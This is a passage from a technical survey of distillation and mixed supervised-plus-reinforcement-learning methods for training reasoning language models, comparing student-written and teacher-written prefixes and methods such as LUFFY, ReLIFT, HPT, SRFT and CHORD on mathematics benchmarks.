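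### Changing only the author of the prefix

*RL Starts before RL* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test with students that can already reason at length. The teacher, Qwen3-VL-32B, and the student, Qwen3-VL-8B, are vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The student wrote the traces in two of the four runs, and the teacher wrote them in the other two. All four runs used the teacher's full next-token probabilities at every position, so teacher-written and student-written traces carried the same kind of information. Every student then went through the same RL stage. The scores are averages over twenty benchmarks.

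| Author of the prefixes | Divergence | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Reverse KL | 60.66 | 63.02 |
| Student | Forward KL | 60.17 | 64.87 |
| Teacher | Reverse KL | 57.09 | 61.90 |
| Teacher | Forward KL | 56.12 | 59.20 |
| No distillation | – | 58.83 | 61.68 |

Student-written prefixes did better than teacher-written ones in all four comparisons. Before RL, the difference was 3.57 points with reverse KL and 4.05 with forward KL. After RL, it was 1.12 points with reverse KL and 5.67 with forward KL.

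Distillation on teacher-written text made the student worse, at least until RL. Exposure mismatch could explain this if the student learned to start solutions the way the teacher does but couldn't finish them. Ordinary forgetting could also explain it, since the student scored 49% on AIME 2024 before distillation and so had considerable ability to lose.

The RL stage helps to tell these explanations apart, because a handicap from exposure mismatch should shrink once the student practises on its own prefixes. The gap fell to about a third of its earlier size with reverse KL but grew with forward KL, where the student with teacher-written prefixes finished 2.5 points below one that had skipped distillation. Practice on its own text didn't remove that student's handicap, so a lack of practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

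The experiment used only this vision-language pair. The benchmarks include reading text in images and general questions with short answers, but the paper doesn't give separate benchmark scores for the students trained on teacher-written prefixes, so the results can't show whether the gap widens with response length. Dong and colleagues also don't list the distillation settings for those runs or match the compute.

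In an equally controlled test with smaller models, Piskorz and colleagues found almost no difference between student-written and teacher-written text. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, and repeated every run with three random seeds. The best settings averaged 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. With forward KL, the score stayed between 71% and 73% whoever wrote the text. With reverse KL, it ranged from 35% to 72%, and student-written text did better. Student-written text also helped on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, but this benefit didn't reliably persist after a later RL stage.

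The two studies disagree most about forward KL, where Dong and colleagues found their largest gap and Piskorz and colleagues found none. Short answers may be part of the reason, because they leave less room for drift, although Piskorz and colleagues report that their broader conclusions also held on tasks with longer reasoning. The learning rate may also have contributed. In Piskorz and colleagues' tests, the higher of two rates lowered the students' scores on unrelated benchmarks by 11 to 14 points, while the lower one changed them by at most 1.3. An unsuitable rate could have caused some of the damage in the vision-language runs with teacher-written text.

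*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that supports Dong and colleagues. It compared distillation on two fixed sets of traces, one sampled once from the student before training and the other written by the teacher, with all other settings the same. The student-written set gave better results for both model pairs tested. Since neither set changed during training, fresh sampling can't explain the advantage.

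### Preparing a student for RL

Dong and colleagues also ran a text experiment with Qwen3-32B as the teacher and Qwen3-8B as the student. They compared three starting points for the same RL stage: the original student, the student after SFT on the teacher's verified solutions, and the student after on-policy distillation with reverse KL. They averaged scores over eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting point | Before RL | After RL |
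|---|---|---|
| Original student | 36.48 | 51.90 |
| After SFT | 37.75 | 47.48 |
| After on-policy distillation | 37.02 | 59.18 |

Distillation raised the score by only half a point, yet after RL the distilled student was 7.28 points ahead of the original one. SFT produced the highest score before RL but the lowest after it. No run used full probabilities on teacher-written traces, so the difference can't be attributed to the prefixes alone.

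Before RL, the distilled student solved about as many problems as the original student, so it didn't give RL more to reinforce. With 64 attempts per problem, the original student solved 80.4% of a set of practice problems at least once, and the distilled one 80.0%. GRPO needs groups with both right and wrong answers to learn, and the share of such eight-response groups was also nearly the same, at 53.5% and 54.4%.

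Dong and colleagues suggest that distillation brings the student closer to the teacher while keeping alternatives open for RL to explore. They support this with three measurements on each student's own text. The first is entropy at words typical of reasoning, such as "suppose" and "however". Entropy is high when the student spreads probability over many continuations. The other two measurements compare the student's 20 most probable tokens with the teacher's. Top-token agreement is how often both models rank the same token first. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL, also compares the probabilities of the other candidates and is lower when the models agree more closely.

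| Starting point | Entropy at reasoning words | Top-token agreement | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original student | 0.971 | 93.58% | 0.01701 |
| After SFT | 0.242 | 94.25% | 0.01720 |
| After on-policy distillation | 1.048 | 93.82% | 0.01468 |

After SFT, the student's most probable token matches the teacher's most often, but its other probabilities match least well, and its distribution seems far more concentrated. RL would then have few alternatives to sample.

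The entropy figure is less convincing than it first appears, because much of the drop may come from wrong answers that never end. The SFT student's entropy averaged 0.242 overall, but it was 0.820 in correct responses, not far below the original student's 0.998, and 0.202 in wrong ones. For the overall average to be that low, correct responses must have contained only about 6% of the reasoning words. In a separate sample, about 29% of this student's responses were correct, so wrong responses must have averaged about six times as many reasoning words as correct ones. Very long text with almost no uncertainty is typical of repetition loops.

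In the vision-language experiment, entropy after SFT was low in correct responses too. Yet the SFT student gained 8.43 points from RL, compared with 2.85 for the original model and 2.36 for the distilled student. It started from a lower score, but low entropy didn't stop it from learning. Dong and colleagues report none of these measurements for students trained on teacher-written prefixes with full probabilities, so their explanation doesn't cover their cleanest evidence.

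The choice of student also limits how far the text result generalizes. The paper calls the student "Base", but Qwen3-8B is a finished assistant that Alibaba had already trained in reasoning, partly with RL. The entropy and agreement measurements used its non-thinking mode, which skips the long reasoning. SFT raised this student's AIME 2024 score only from 24.9% to 25.6%, while Thinking Machines got a true base model to 60% with SFT. The poor final result after SFT therefore doesn't show how well SFT-then-RL works for base models, such as the one on the shared test bed.

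### Weaker guidance on long student traces

The reversed mismatch from the previous section also affects on-policy distillation, because the teacher evaluates text the student wrote. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, criticise the common assumption that the teacher is a "static oracle", equally reliable after any prefix. They had a 32-billion-parameter teacher, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, finish AIME solutions begun by a 1.5-billion-parameter student. In their fitted curve, the teacher's accuracy falls from an upper limit of 75% to a floor of 41% as the student's part gets longer, most steeply at about 7,400 tokens. When the student had already gone through on-policy distillation, the floor was 23%.

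The teacher also became less confident, whereas it stayed much more confident on its own text. This matters for the loss because if the teacher spreads its probability evenly over many tokens, its probabilities no longer show which of them is better. Liu and colleagues argue that the student then drifts further, which weakens the guidance again.

Difficulty could explain part of the drop in accuracy, as in other comparisons by length, because prefixes of 14,000 tokens probably come mostly from hard problems. Distillation may strengthen this selection effect if it helps the student finish easier problems sooner. Mistakes in the prefix also matter. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates correct from incorrect student traces and finds that the teacher succeeds markedly less often as incorrect prefixes get longer. It therefore distills on the whole response when the student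 succeeds and on only an early part when the student fails. *Knowing When to Teach* (2026) reports a similar decline across several languages.

If later guidance is poor, training on longer responses should bring little benefit. Liu and colleagues varied the maximum length of the training responses and tested every student with up to 39,000 tokens. Averaged over three years of AIME, the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored as follows:

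| Maximum length in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No distillation | 21.3 |
| 3,000 tokens | 36.4 |
| 9,000 tokens | 37.2 |
| 16,000 tokens | 37.4 |
| 39,000 tokens | 35.1 |

The differences among the distilled students are close to what sampling noise could produce. Even so, the first 3,000 tokens accounted for nearly all of the improvement, which fits poorly with the view that reasoning models suffer mainly from a lack of practice on their own long prefixes. Either the student applies what it learned early in a response to later positions, or the guidance at those positions is too weak to add much.

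*Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) also found that a student can recover much of its teacher's performance by training on shortened versions of its own responses. To test whether a good opening was enough, the researchers had an untrained student continue from the beginnings of teacher solutions. This helped only modestly, far less than distillation on the student's own shortened responses. However, when Zhao and colleagues held the number of training tokens constant, training on complete traces worked better than training on the first quarter, half or three quarters of them. Their traces came from the student before training and were usually shorter, which may have kept the teacher's guidance useful to the end.

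As a remedy, Liu and colleagues add a reward for tokens that leave the teacher more confident about the next token. Average scores rose by 1.6 points for the small student and 2.6 for a larger one. When they made this reward ten times stronger, the student began to write repetitive text, which raises the teacher's confidence without solving the problem.

Fu and colleagues show the same weakness in ordinary on-policy distillation. In one example, the student is stuck in a repetition loop and the teacher gives the repeated tokens high probability, so the loss hardly penalises them. They also describe two other failures. Most sampled tokens have a negative advantage, so the few positive ones, often filler, have too much influence. The two models may also split the same text into different tokens. If the student splits the marker that opens its reasoning into three tokens and the teacher would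 split it into three different ones, the loss penalises the student for text the teacher would also have written.

Their fix compares the two models over the teacher's most probable tokens instead of the one token the student sampled. On five mathematics benchmarks, ordinary on-policy distillation raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average from 28.2 to 36.4, and the fix raised it to 41.7. But ordinary distillation reached 40.7 once the researchers excluded the mismatched markers from the loss. Most of the fix's gain over ordinary distillation therefore came from repairing a technical fault unrelated to long prefixes, and much of that part came from solving five more problems on AIME 2024.

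Results also depend on the choice of student. Liu and colleagues couldn't get stable results with a small Qwen3 reasoning model, which improved at first and then got steadily worse. They suspect that its extensive earlier RL had left too little for the teacher to correct. Nobody has explained why training with forward KL on student-written text collapsed after about 50 updates in their experiments but gave Dong and colleagues their best final score.

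### Stored traces and borrowed prefixes

Ordinary on-policy distillation discards each response after use because the updated student would write something slightly different. In *Lightning OPD*, Wu, Han and Cai (2026) tested whether this is necessary. They fine-tuned a base model on its teacher's traces, sampled one response per question from the resulting student, and stored the teacher's probabilities for those responses. They then trained the student on this fixed set. The student's probabilities, and therefore the advantages, still changed during training.

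| Student | Training | Mathematics average | GPU hours after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | SFT only | 47.6 | – |
| | Fresh responses | 54.4 | 72 |
| | Stored responses | 55.4 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT only | 50.8 | – |
| | Fresh responses | 55.6 | 120 |
| | Stored responses | 57.0 | 30 |

Training on stored responses worked at least as well as training on fresh ones, with about a quarter of the compute. Wu and colleagues prove that the two methods give identical updates at the start, and that any later difference is limited by how far the student has moved from the model that wrote the responses. In their runs, the student moved little. The method works best when the same teacher supplies both the SFT traces and the later probabilities. When they switched teachers after SFT, as Thinking Machines had done, the larger student lost 6.8 points with stored responses and 3.7 with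 fresh ones.

Zhao and colleagues found that stored traces from the untrained student often work better than fresh ones. The stored traces did better for 14 of 17 teacher-student pairs and trailed by at most 2.6 points for the other three. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher, a 4-billion-parameter student's average score on recent competition problems rose from 18.3 to 44.9 with fresh traces and to 57.4 with stored ones, compared with 62.1 for the teacher.

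Stored traces helped most where the student's and teacher's most probable tokens overlapped least. In such pairs, the student's fresh responses tended to grow longer during training, and their later parts became less like what the teacher would write. Zhao and colleagues conclude that training text should stay close to both models. Most students in these experiments were finished assistants, and SFT on teacher traces before distillation made their results worse, which is consistent with Dong's text experiment.

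These results show that the prefixes needn't come from the current version of the student. They don't show that teacher-written text is a good substitute, because the student wrote all the stored traces. When a method gradually shifts its training text towards the current student, a closer match may not always be better.

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, replaced part of the student's text with the teacher's. The student models solve problems over several turns, for example by writing Python code, reading its output and continuing. In prefix replay, the earlier turns come from a recorded teacher run, the student writes only the current turn, and the teacher scores each token the student writes. Training doesn't require running the tools, because the recording already contains their outputs.

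They describe the trade-off with a bound on the gap between the loss they can train on and an ideal one, which would measure the student on its own histories against perfect guidance:

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\sum_{t}\Big[\,2B\;\mathrm{TV}(d_S^{\,t},\rho_t)+\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho_t}[\epsilon_t(h)]\Big]$$

Here ρ_t is the distribution of histories used in training at turn t, d_S^t is the distribution the student would produce, and B is the largest possible loss. The last term, ε_t, is the error from the teacher's imperfect guidance after history h. Student-written histories make the first term zero but may increase the second, while teacher-written histories tend to increase the first and reduce the second. The bound doesn't determine which effect is larger.

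Since a teacher's history differs more from the student's with every turn, replay favours early turns. It draws turn t with probability proportional to 0.6^t, so the first turn comes up almost eight times as often as the fifth. The averages over six mathematics benchmarks were:

| Teacher | Student | SFT on teacher runs | On-policy distillation | Prefix replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | 46.1 | 55.1 | 57.2 |
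| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | 45.0 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | – | 51.1 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-8B | – | 56.5 | 56.8 |

Replay was slightly ahead in every comparison except on search tasks, where the two methods tied. It was also at least four times as fast per response. Liao and colleagues say that replay helps most when the teacher is much stronger than the student, but for the 4-billion-parameter student the gain was smallest with the largest teacher.

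The large lead over SFT is harder to interpret because SFT, though it used the same teacher runs, had a learning rate 50 times as high and no access to the teacher's probabilities. Replay also still trains the student on its own prefixes within each turn, and a turn may contain a long stretch of reasoning. It shows that the student doesn't need to have written everything before that turn. Recordings of the teacher even worked better than those of a stronger model, perhaps because the teacher's guidance is best after text it might have written itself.

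These tasks were short, with at most 16 tool calls in mathematics and four in search. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026) reports that favouring early turns doesn't carry over to tasks with tens or hundreds of turns. Its alternative method records runs that the student begins and the teacher completes, and uses the later results of each run to help decide which turns to replay.

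## Reinforcement learning with whole external traces mixed in

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that can supply next-token probabilities after any prefix. Developers often have only a set of finished external traces and an answer checker, which are enough for mixed SFT-RL methods. The main purpose of these methods is to let RL make progress on questions the student can't yet solve. Whether they also reduce exposure mismatch depends on which text the student learns to continue.

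### When every rollout fails

GRPO learns nothing from a question when all the rollouts fail, which can happen even on questions the student sometimes solves. With eight rollouts, a student that solves a question 5% of the time will fail all eight about 66% of the time, and one that solves it 1% of the time will fail all eight about 92% of the time.

If most of the training questions are this hard, RL stalls. Yan and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.1-8B, which is weaker at mathematics than the usual Qwen student, on an easy and a hard set of problems. RL worked on the easy set, but on the hard set the training reward collapsed to zero.

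SFT can help here because it doesn't depend on the student's success. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, sorted 1,000 validation problems by how many of eight attempts Qwen2.5-Math-7B got right before training. They then trained one copy with RL and another with SFT, for 120 steps each. RL did better on problems the model had solved at least three times, and SFT did better on those it had never solved. But the SFT copy also failed some problems the model could solve before training, which the RL copy mostly avoided.

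### An external trace in the group

Yan and colleagues' method, LUFFY ("Learning to reason Under oFF-policY guidance"), replaces one of the eight rollouts with an external trace from DeepSeek-R1. The trace has already passed the answer checker, so its reward is 1. Later mixed methods regularly use LUFFY as a baseline.

Suppose the seven remaining rollouts all fail. The mean reward is 1/8, so the external trace has an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = +0.875 and each failed rollout has an advantage of −0.125. (With GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, these would be about +2.65 and −0.38.) The question now produces an update, whereas plain RL would have produced none.

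As the student improves, the advantages change:

| Correct rollouts, out of seven | External trace | Each correct rollout | Each failed rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.875 | – | −0.125 |
| 2 | +0.625 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| 4 | +0.375 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | – |

The external trace's influence on each question therefore falls without any schedule as the student learns to solve it, and rises again if the student later forgets how.

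Training maximises

$$\frac{1}{Z}\Big[\sum_{t} f\big(p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\,A_{\text{ext}}+\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\Big]$$

The first sum covers the tokens of the external trace, the second is the usual GRPO term for the rollouts, and Z is a scaling factor. The function f replaces the ratio ρ, whose denominator is the token's probability under the model that wrote the text. For an external trace that model is the teacher, so the correct ratio would be p_S/p_T. Yan and colleagues set p_T to 1 for every token. Published datasets rarely include the teacher's probabilities, and even when they do, the teacher may split text into different tokens. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* that this shortcut makes training more stable but introduces considerable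 bias.

Even the exact ratio would do little to correct exposure mismatch. It accounts for how likely each model is to choose the token at position t, but not for how likely each is to have generated the tokens before it. Correcting for that would require multiplying the ratios of all the earlier tokens. If those ratios averaged 0.9, their product after 1,000 tokens would be about 10⁻⁴⁶, and the external trace would have almost no influence. When LUFFY trains on the external trace, the prefixes therefore still follow the teacher's distribution, as they do in SFT.

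### Weights for unfamiliar tokens

The simplest choice for f is f(p) = p, where p is the student's probability for the token. The gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, so each token gets p times the weight it would have in SFT. A token with probability 0.9 gets 90 times the weight of one with probability 0.01.

Yan and colleagues found that this version mostly reinforced tokens the student already favoured. Its entropy collapsed faster than in plain RL. It gained accuracy quickly at first, but then levelled off, and plain RL eventually caught up. They therefore used a shaping function,

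$$f(p)=\frac{p}{p+0.1}$$

which gives each token a weight, relative to SFT, of

$$p\,f'(p)=\frac{0.1\,p}{(p+0.1)^2}$$

| Student's probability for the token | SFT | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.090 |

Shaping gives tokens of probability 0.01 and 0.9 nearly equal weight. The weight is highest at 0.1, for tokens the student would generate only occasionally. A token at 0.001 still gets very little weight, so LUFFY doesn't force the student to copy text it would almost never generate. The constant 0.1 came from experiment. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which re-ran LUFFY as a baseline, tried 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 and also chose 0.1.

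With shaping, LUFFY averaged 50.1 on the six mathematics benchmarks. The paper's main reported result is a 6.4-point lead over earlier RL methods, which used no external traces and often trained on different problems. In the paper's own runs, RL alone scored 45.5, SFT alone 44.1 and SFT-then-RL 48.2. More than half of LUFFY's 1.9-point lead over SFT-then-RL comes from OlympiadBench, where it scored 57.2 against 50.4. The two methods tied on AIME 2025, and SFT-then-RL did better on Minerva.

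On three tests outside mathematics, LUFFY averaged 57.8, compared with 44.8 for SFT-then-RL. RL alone reached 57.3, so external traces added little there, and LUFFY did better than SFT-then-RL because it avoided the damage SFT had done. LUFFY also used 59% of the computing time of SFT-then-RL, partly because students write very long rollouts after SFT.

### Supervised steps only where RL fails

Two other methods keep external traces out of the group and use them for ordinary SFT on the hardest questions. Ma and colleagues propose ReLIFT ("Reinforcement Learning Interleaved with Online Fine-Tuning"), which mostly runs plain RL. When all eight rollouts for a question fail, the method puts the question in a buffer together with a correct external trace. Once the buffer holds a full batch, the student takes one SFT step on it, with the loss

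$$L_{\text{FT}}=-\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t}\Big[\log p_\theta(s_t\mid x,s_{<t})+\alpha H_t\Big]$$

where s is the external trace, H_t is the student's entropy at position t and α is 0.0001. The entropy term discourages the student from becoming too certain of the teacher's wording. SFT steps are frequent early on and become rarer as the student fails fewer questions.

ReLIFT averaged 52.6 on five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a test of general academic knowledge. Two versions of SFT-then-RL scored 50.7 and 50.8, and LUFFY scored 50.9. On the mathematics benchmarks alone, ReLIFT led SFT-then-RL by only about 1 point. ReLIFT used about 8,600 external traces, compared with 46,000 for LUFFY.

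Ma and colleagues also varied when the SFT steps happen and which questions they use. Training collapsed when every RL step was followed by an SFT step on the same batch. SFT steps at regular intervals, with the same total number of traces, gave lower accuracy and longer responses than ReLIFT. Keeping ReLIFT's timing but filling the buffer with easier questions also lowered accuracy and lengthened responses. The choice of questions therefore seems to matter at least as much as gradually reducing external text.

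Lv and colleagues apply the same idea to each question immediately. Their method, Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), samples eight rollouts and calculates the share P that are correct. The loss for the question is

$$L=\begin{cases}L_{\text{SFT}} & \text{if } P\le\gamma\\ L_{\text{RL}} & \text{if } P>\gamma\end{cases}$$

γ is 0 for the Qwen models, so a single correct rollout switches the question to RL. For the weaker LLaMA model, γ is 2/8. The share of external data starts high, falls as the student improves, and settles at a low level. It takes longer to fall with a 1.5-billion-parameter student than with the 7-billion-parameter one.

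On the six benchmarks, HPT averaged 52.7, ahead of LUFFY at 49.8 and SFT-then-RL at 46.5. With the 1.5-billion-parameter student, raising γ to 1/8 or 2/8, which means more SFT, lowered the average from 41.9 to about 39. Replacing the simple SFT loss on failed questions with LUFFY's more elaborately weighted loss for external traces lowered it to 38.1.

### Adding the two losses

Another option is to train on both external traces and the model's own text throughout training. The simplest version, which adds the SFT and RL losses together, has had mixed results. Yan and colleagues averaged 40.1 with it, lower than with either method alone. Ma and colleagues also report a score for it, but all six response lengths listed beside that score are identical to those for SFT alone, so the row probably contains a copying error.

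Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, found instead that the plain sum trained more efficiently than SFT-then-RL. They then improved on it with weights that depend on the student's entropy H. Their loss in Supervised Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (SRFT) is

$$L=0.5\,e^{-H}L_{\text{SFT}}^{\text{ext}}+L_{\text{RL}}^{\text{ext}}+0.1\,e^{H}L^{\text{correct}}+L^{\text{failed}}$$

The first two terms use the external trace, the first with the SFT loss and the second inside the group, as in LUFFY but without shaping. The last two raise the probability of the student's correct rollouts and lower that of its failed ones. As the student's uncertainty H rises, the SFT weight falls, so that unfamiliar text disturbs the student less, and the weight on correct rollouts rises. The two weights are 0.41 and 0.12 at H = 0.2, and 0.18 and 0.27 at H = 1. Correct rollouts count for much less than failed ones,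 which always have a weight of 1. This is meant to keep the student from settling on a few solutions too soon.

SRFT averages 59.1 on five benchmarks (not including AIME 2025), compared with 54.5 for SFT-then-RL and 55.5 for LUFFY. The average fell to 55.1 when Fu and colleagues fixed the SFT weight at 1, and to 56.2 when they fixed the weight on correct rollouts at 1. They take this as support for the entropy-based weights. However, the entropy-based SFT weight never exceeds 0.5, so fixing it at 1 at least doubled it, and the weight on correct rollouts probably rose severalfold. Smaller constants might have worked as well as the entropy-based weights.

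The result is also hard to reproduce. Lv and colleagues wrote their own version because the official code wasn't public, and it averaged about 50 on the same five benchmarks.

### CHORD and the dip at the start of imitation

CHORD ("Controllable Harmonization of On- and Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Weighting") comes closest to the idea of a gradual shift. In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished assistant with a settled style, whereas the experiments above mostly start from base models. The Qwen model's answers to mathematics problems average 659 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1's average 6,132.

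During SFT on R1's traces, the student's accuracy on MATH-500 fell, then rose above its starting level, then declined slightly. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern "shift-readapt-overfit". They argue that imitation first disrupts the student's way of working, and that exposure bias worsens the initial drop because the student can't handle the text it now writes.

The response lengths fit this explanation. After one pass over the traces, the student's answers averaged 9,966 tokens, much longer than R1's. The student's AIME 2024 score had also dropped, from 11.7% to 8.5%. Apparently it had learned to write in R1's style but not to reach an answer efficiently. This resembles the overlong responses the DASD team found, although the test problems may also have been harder than those in the training traces.

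But the student recovered through more SFT, in which the teacher still wrote every prefix, and its AIME 2024 score reached 15.8%. If exposure mismatch contributed to the dip, the student didn't need practice on its own text to get past it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the mismatch shrinks as the student's writing becomes more like the teacher's, which agrees with the theoretical link between low teacher-forced loss and free-running behaviour.

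To avoid a sudden change, CHORD combines the losses as

$$L=(1-\mu)\,L_{\text{GRPO}}+\mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

In the CHORD-μ version, the global weight μ falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps and then stays there. SFT-then-RL fits the same formula, with μ at 1 during the first stage and 0 during the second. Even with CHORD-μ's gradual decrease, the training reward dipped before it rose.

A second version, CHORD-φ, keeps μ at 0.1 and multiplies the SFT loss at each token by

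$$\phi=p\,(1-p)$$

where p is the student's probability for the token. This weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01. CHORD-φ therefore learns mainly from tokens the student is unsure about. It gives a token of probability 0.01 about an eighth of the weight that LUFFY's shaping would.

### Whether the decay matters

Zhang and colleagues compared the falling μ of CHORD-μ with constant values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. All three constants led to lower training rewards than the falling μ. The two larger ones did worse than RL alone, and 0.02 did not significantly improve on it.

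However, the more important comparison is with SFT-then-RL, where μ changes abruptly.

| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 |
| SFT-then-RL, best SFT stage | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 |
| LUFFY | 52.8 | 16.6 | 14.3 | 44.0 |
| CHORD-μ (falling weight) | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 |
| CHORD-φ (constant weight) | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 |

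The gradual version scored 1.0 to 2.4 points higher than the abrupt one in mathematics but 8 points lower on MMLU-Pro. Sampling alone can give each AIME score a standard error of up to 1.2 points, so the AIME differences could be noise.

CHORD-φ has no decay, yet it did about as well as CHORD-μ in mathematics and much better on MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a decaying schedule is "no longer essential" with the token weight. The choice of tokens must matter, because a lower overall weight on the SFT loss doesn't fully explain CHORD-φ's results. Since φ is at most 0.25, the SFT loss in CHORD-φ has a total weight of at most 0.025 per token. A constant μ of 0.02 without φ gives the loss a similar weight but hardly helped.

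The decay is more likely to work by limiting the harm from imitating unfamiliar tokens, which the token weight φ does in another way, than by gradually moving the student onto its own prefixes. If it worked by moving the student, removing it should have hurt performance even with φ in place. The harm from imitating unfamiliar tokens can be severe. When Zhang and colleagues tried a weight that favours the least probable tokens, the student's AMC score fell to 34.4, compared with 55.0 for RL alone in the same setup.

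They also tested a μ that depends on the student's success, on tasks where a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model has to call software tools. They set μ to a threshold minus the average reward, or to 0 if the result was negative. With a threshold of 0.5 the student scored 78.1, slightly above the 77.6 of the fixed schedule. With a threshold of 0.7 it scored 75.6, below both RL alone (77.1) and SFT-then-RL with a short SFT stage (77.2). Changing the threshold therefore moved the score by 2.5 points, more than the 1.0 point that the best schedule gained over RL alone.

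Another experiment on these tasks supports the view that unfamiliar text is part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues replaced R1's traces with traces from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a weaker model whose style is closer to the student's. SFT-then-RL improved from 76.1 to 77.7 and CHORD-μ from 77.6 to 78.1, while CHORD-φ stayed about the same.

### Comparing the reported scores

The LUFFY, SRFT, ReLIFT and HPT papers use the same 7-billion-parameter student and 46,000 traces but average over different benchmarks. The next table averages each paper's reported scores on the four benchmarks they share: AIME 2024, AMC, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench.

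| Source of the scores | SFT | SFT-then-RL | LUFFY | Paper's own new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 50.3 | 56.5 | 60.0 | (LUFFY) |
| Fu and colleagues | 58.1 | 59.6 | 60.0 | SRFT, 63.9 |
| Ma and colleagues | 56.0 | 58.9 | 57.6 | ReLIFT, 59.7 |
| Lv and colleagues | 52.5 | 54.8 | 58.7 | HPT, 62.1 |

Every new method beats SFT-then-RL in its own paper, by 0.8 to 7.3 points. But the score for SFT alone varies by 7.8 points from paper to paper, more than any of these leads. The largest lead, HPT's, comes from the paper with the weakest SFT-then-RL result. In the ReLIFT paper, SFT-then-RL beats LUFFY on these four benchmarks. Averages on the same five benchmarks also differ within the SRFT paper, from 47.3 for SFT and 52.5 for SFT-then-RL in an earlier table to 54.3 and 54.5 in the main results.

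Limozin and colleagues later disputed the SFT baselines in these papers, so the reported gains over SFT-then-RL are weak evidence that mixing external traces into RL helps.

### Where the student gets a positive signal

All these methods use external traces whole. When the student trains on the 3,000th token of such a trace, the previous 2,999 are the teacher's, as in SFT. The loss may have a small weight, a falling weight or an advantage, but the prefix stays the same. Scheduled sampling addresses the mismatch by putting the student's own tokens into the prefix. Zhang and colleagues describe CHORD as an extension of scheduled sampling from tokens to losses, but it never mixes the student's and teacher's tokens in one trace. In CHORD, μ changes how much the student learns from external prefixes.

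Only the rollouts can therefore act directly on exposure mismatch, and how much they can teach depends on whether any succeed.

| Method | Positive signal when all rollouts fail | Positive signal when some succeed |
|---|---|---|
| RL only | None | Student's prefixes |
| LUFFY, SRFT | External prefixes | External and student's prefixes |
| ReLIFT, HPT | External prefixes | Student's prefixes |
| CHORD | External prefixes, from other questions | Student's prefixes, and external ones from other questions |

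(CHORD's two sets of problems don't overlap, so its external traces never show the solution to a question that RL is failing.)

In the multiplication example, suppose all seven rollouts contain 17 × 20 = 320 and end with 388. Training on the external trace raises the probability of writing 340, which makes the slip less likely. The trace doesn't show what to do after writing 320, because the teacher never wrote 320. In the two-state model from the theory section, external traces mainly affect the slip rate e, not the recovery rate r.

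LUFFY does give the failed rollouts an advantage of −0.125, but this is almost no help. The update makes every token in them less likely, with no sign of what should replace it. If the student nearly always fails the question, the seven rollouts are simply a sample of what it usually writes, all with the same advantage. The average gradient over such samples is proportional to

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y)=\nabla\sum_y p_\theta(y)=0$$

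because the probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1. Seven samples won't cancel out exactly, but what remains is mostly noise. HPT loses little by ignoring the failed rollouts altogether.

External traces can still help indirectly. A trace in which R1 checks its work may teach the student to check its own, even after mistakes R1 wouldn't make. Once the student occasionally solves a question, RL can reinforce those successes, including ones where the student noticed and fixed a slip. But SFT-then-RL works the same way, with all the external traces before all the rollouts. For exposure mismatch, mixing changes when the student trains on external traces and when it trains on its own text. The training curves in these papers track reward, entropy and length, which can't show whether the student has become better at continuing its own text.

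A method must break up the external trace or do without it to give a positive signal on hard questions in text that the student partly wrote. In *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2026) let a teacher influence which tokens are chosen mainly where the student is uncertain, so the student writes most of the response. The teacher must run during training and share the student's vocabulary. With stored traces, the simplest option is to supply only the beginning of the trace and let the student write the rest.

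## Schedules that move training from external to self-generated tokens

Gradually handing generation over to the student is an older idea than reasoning models. Scheduled sampling applied it to single tokens of supervised data in 2015. Recent RL methods apply it to whole stretches of text. The student continues an external trace from some point, and in several of these methods that point moves towards the start as training goes on. In both cases the student has to continue text that it partly wrote. The main difference is the source of the training signal for that continuation.

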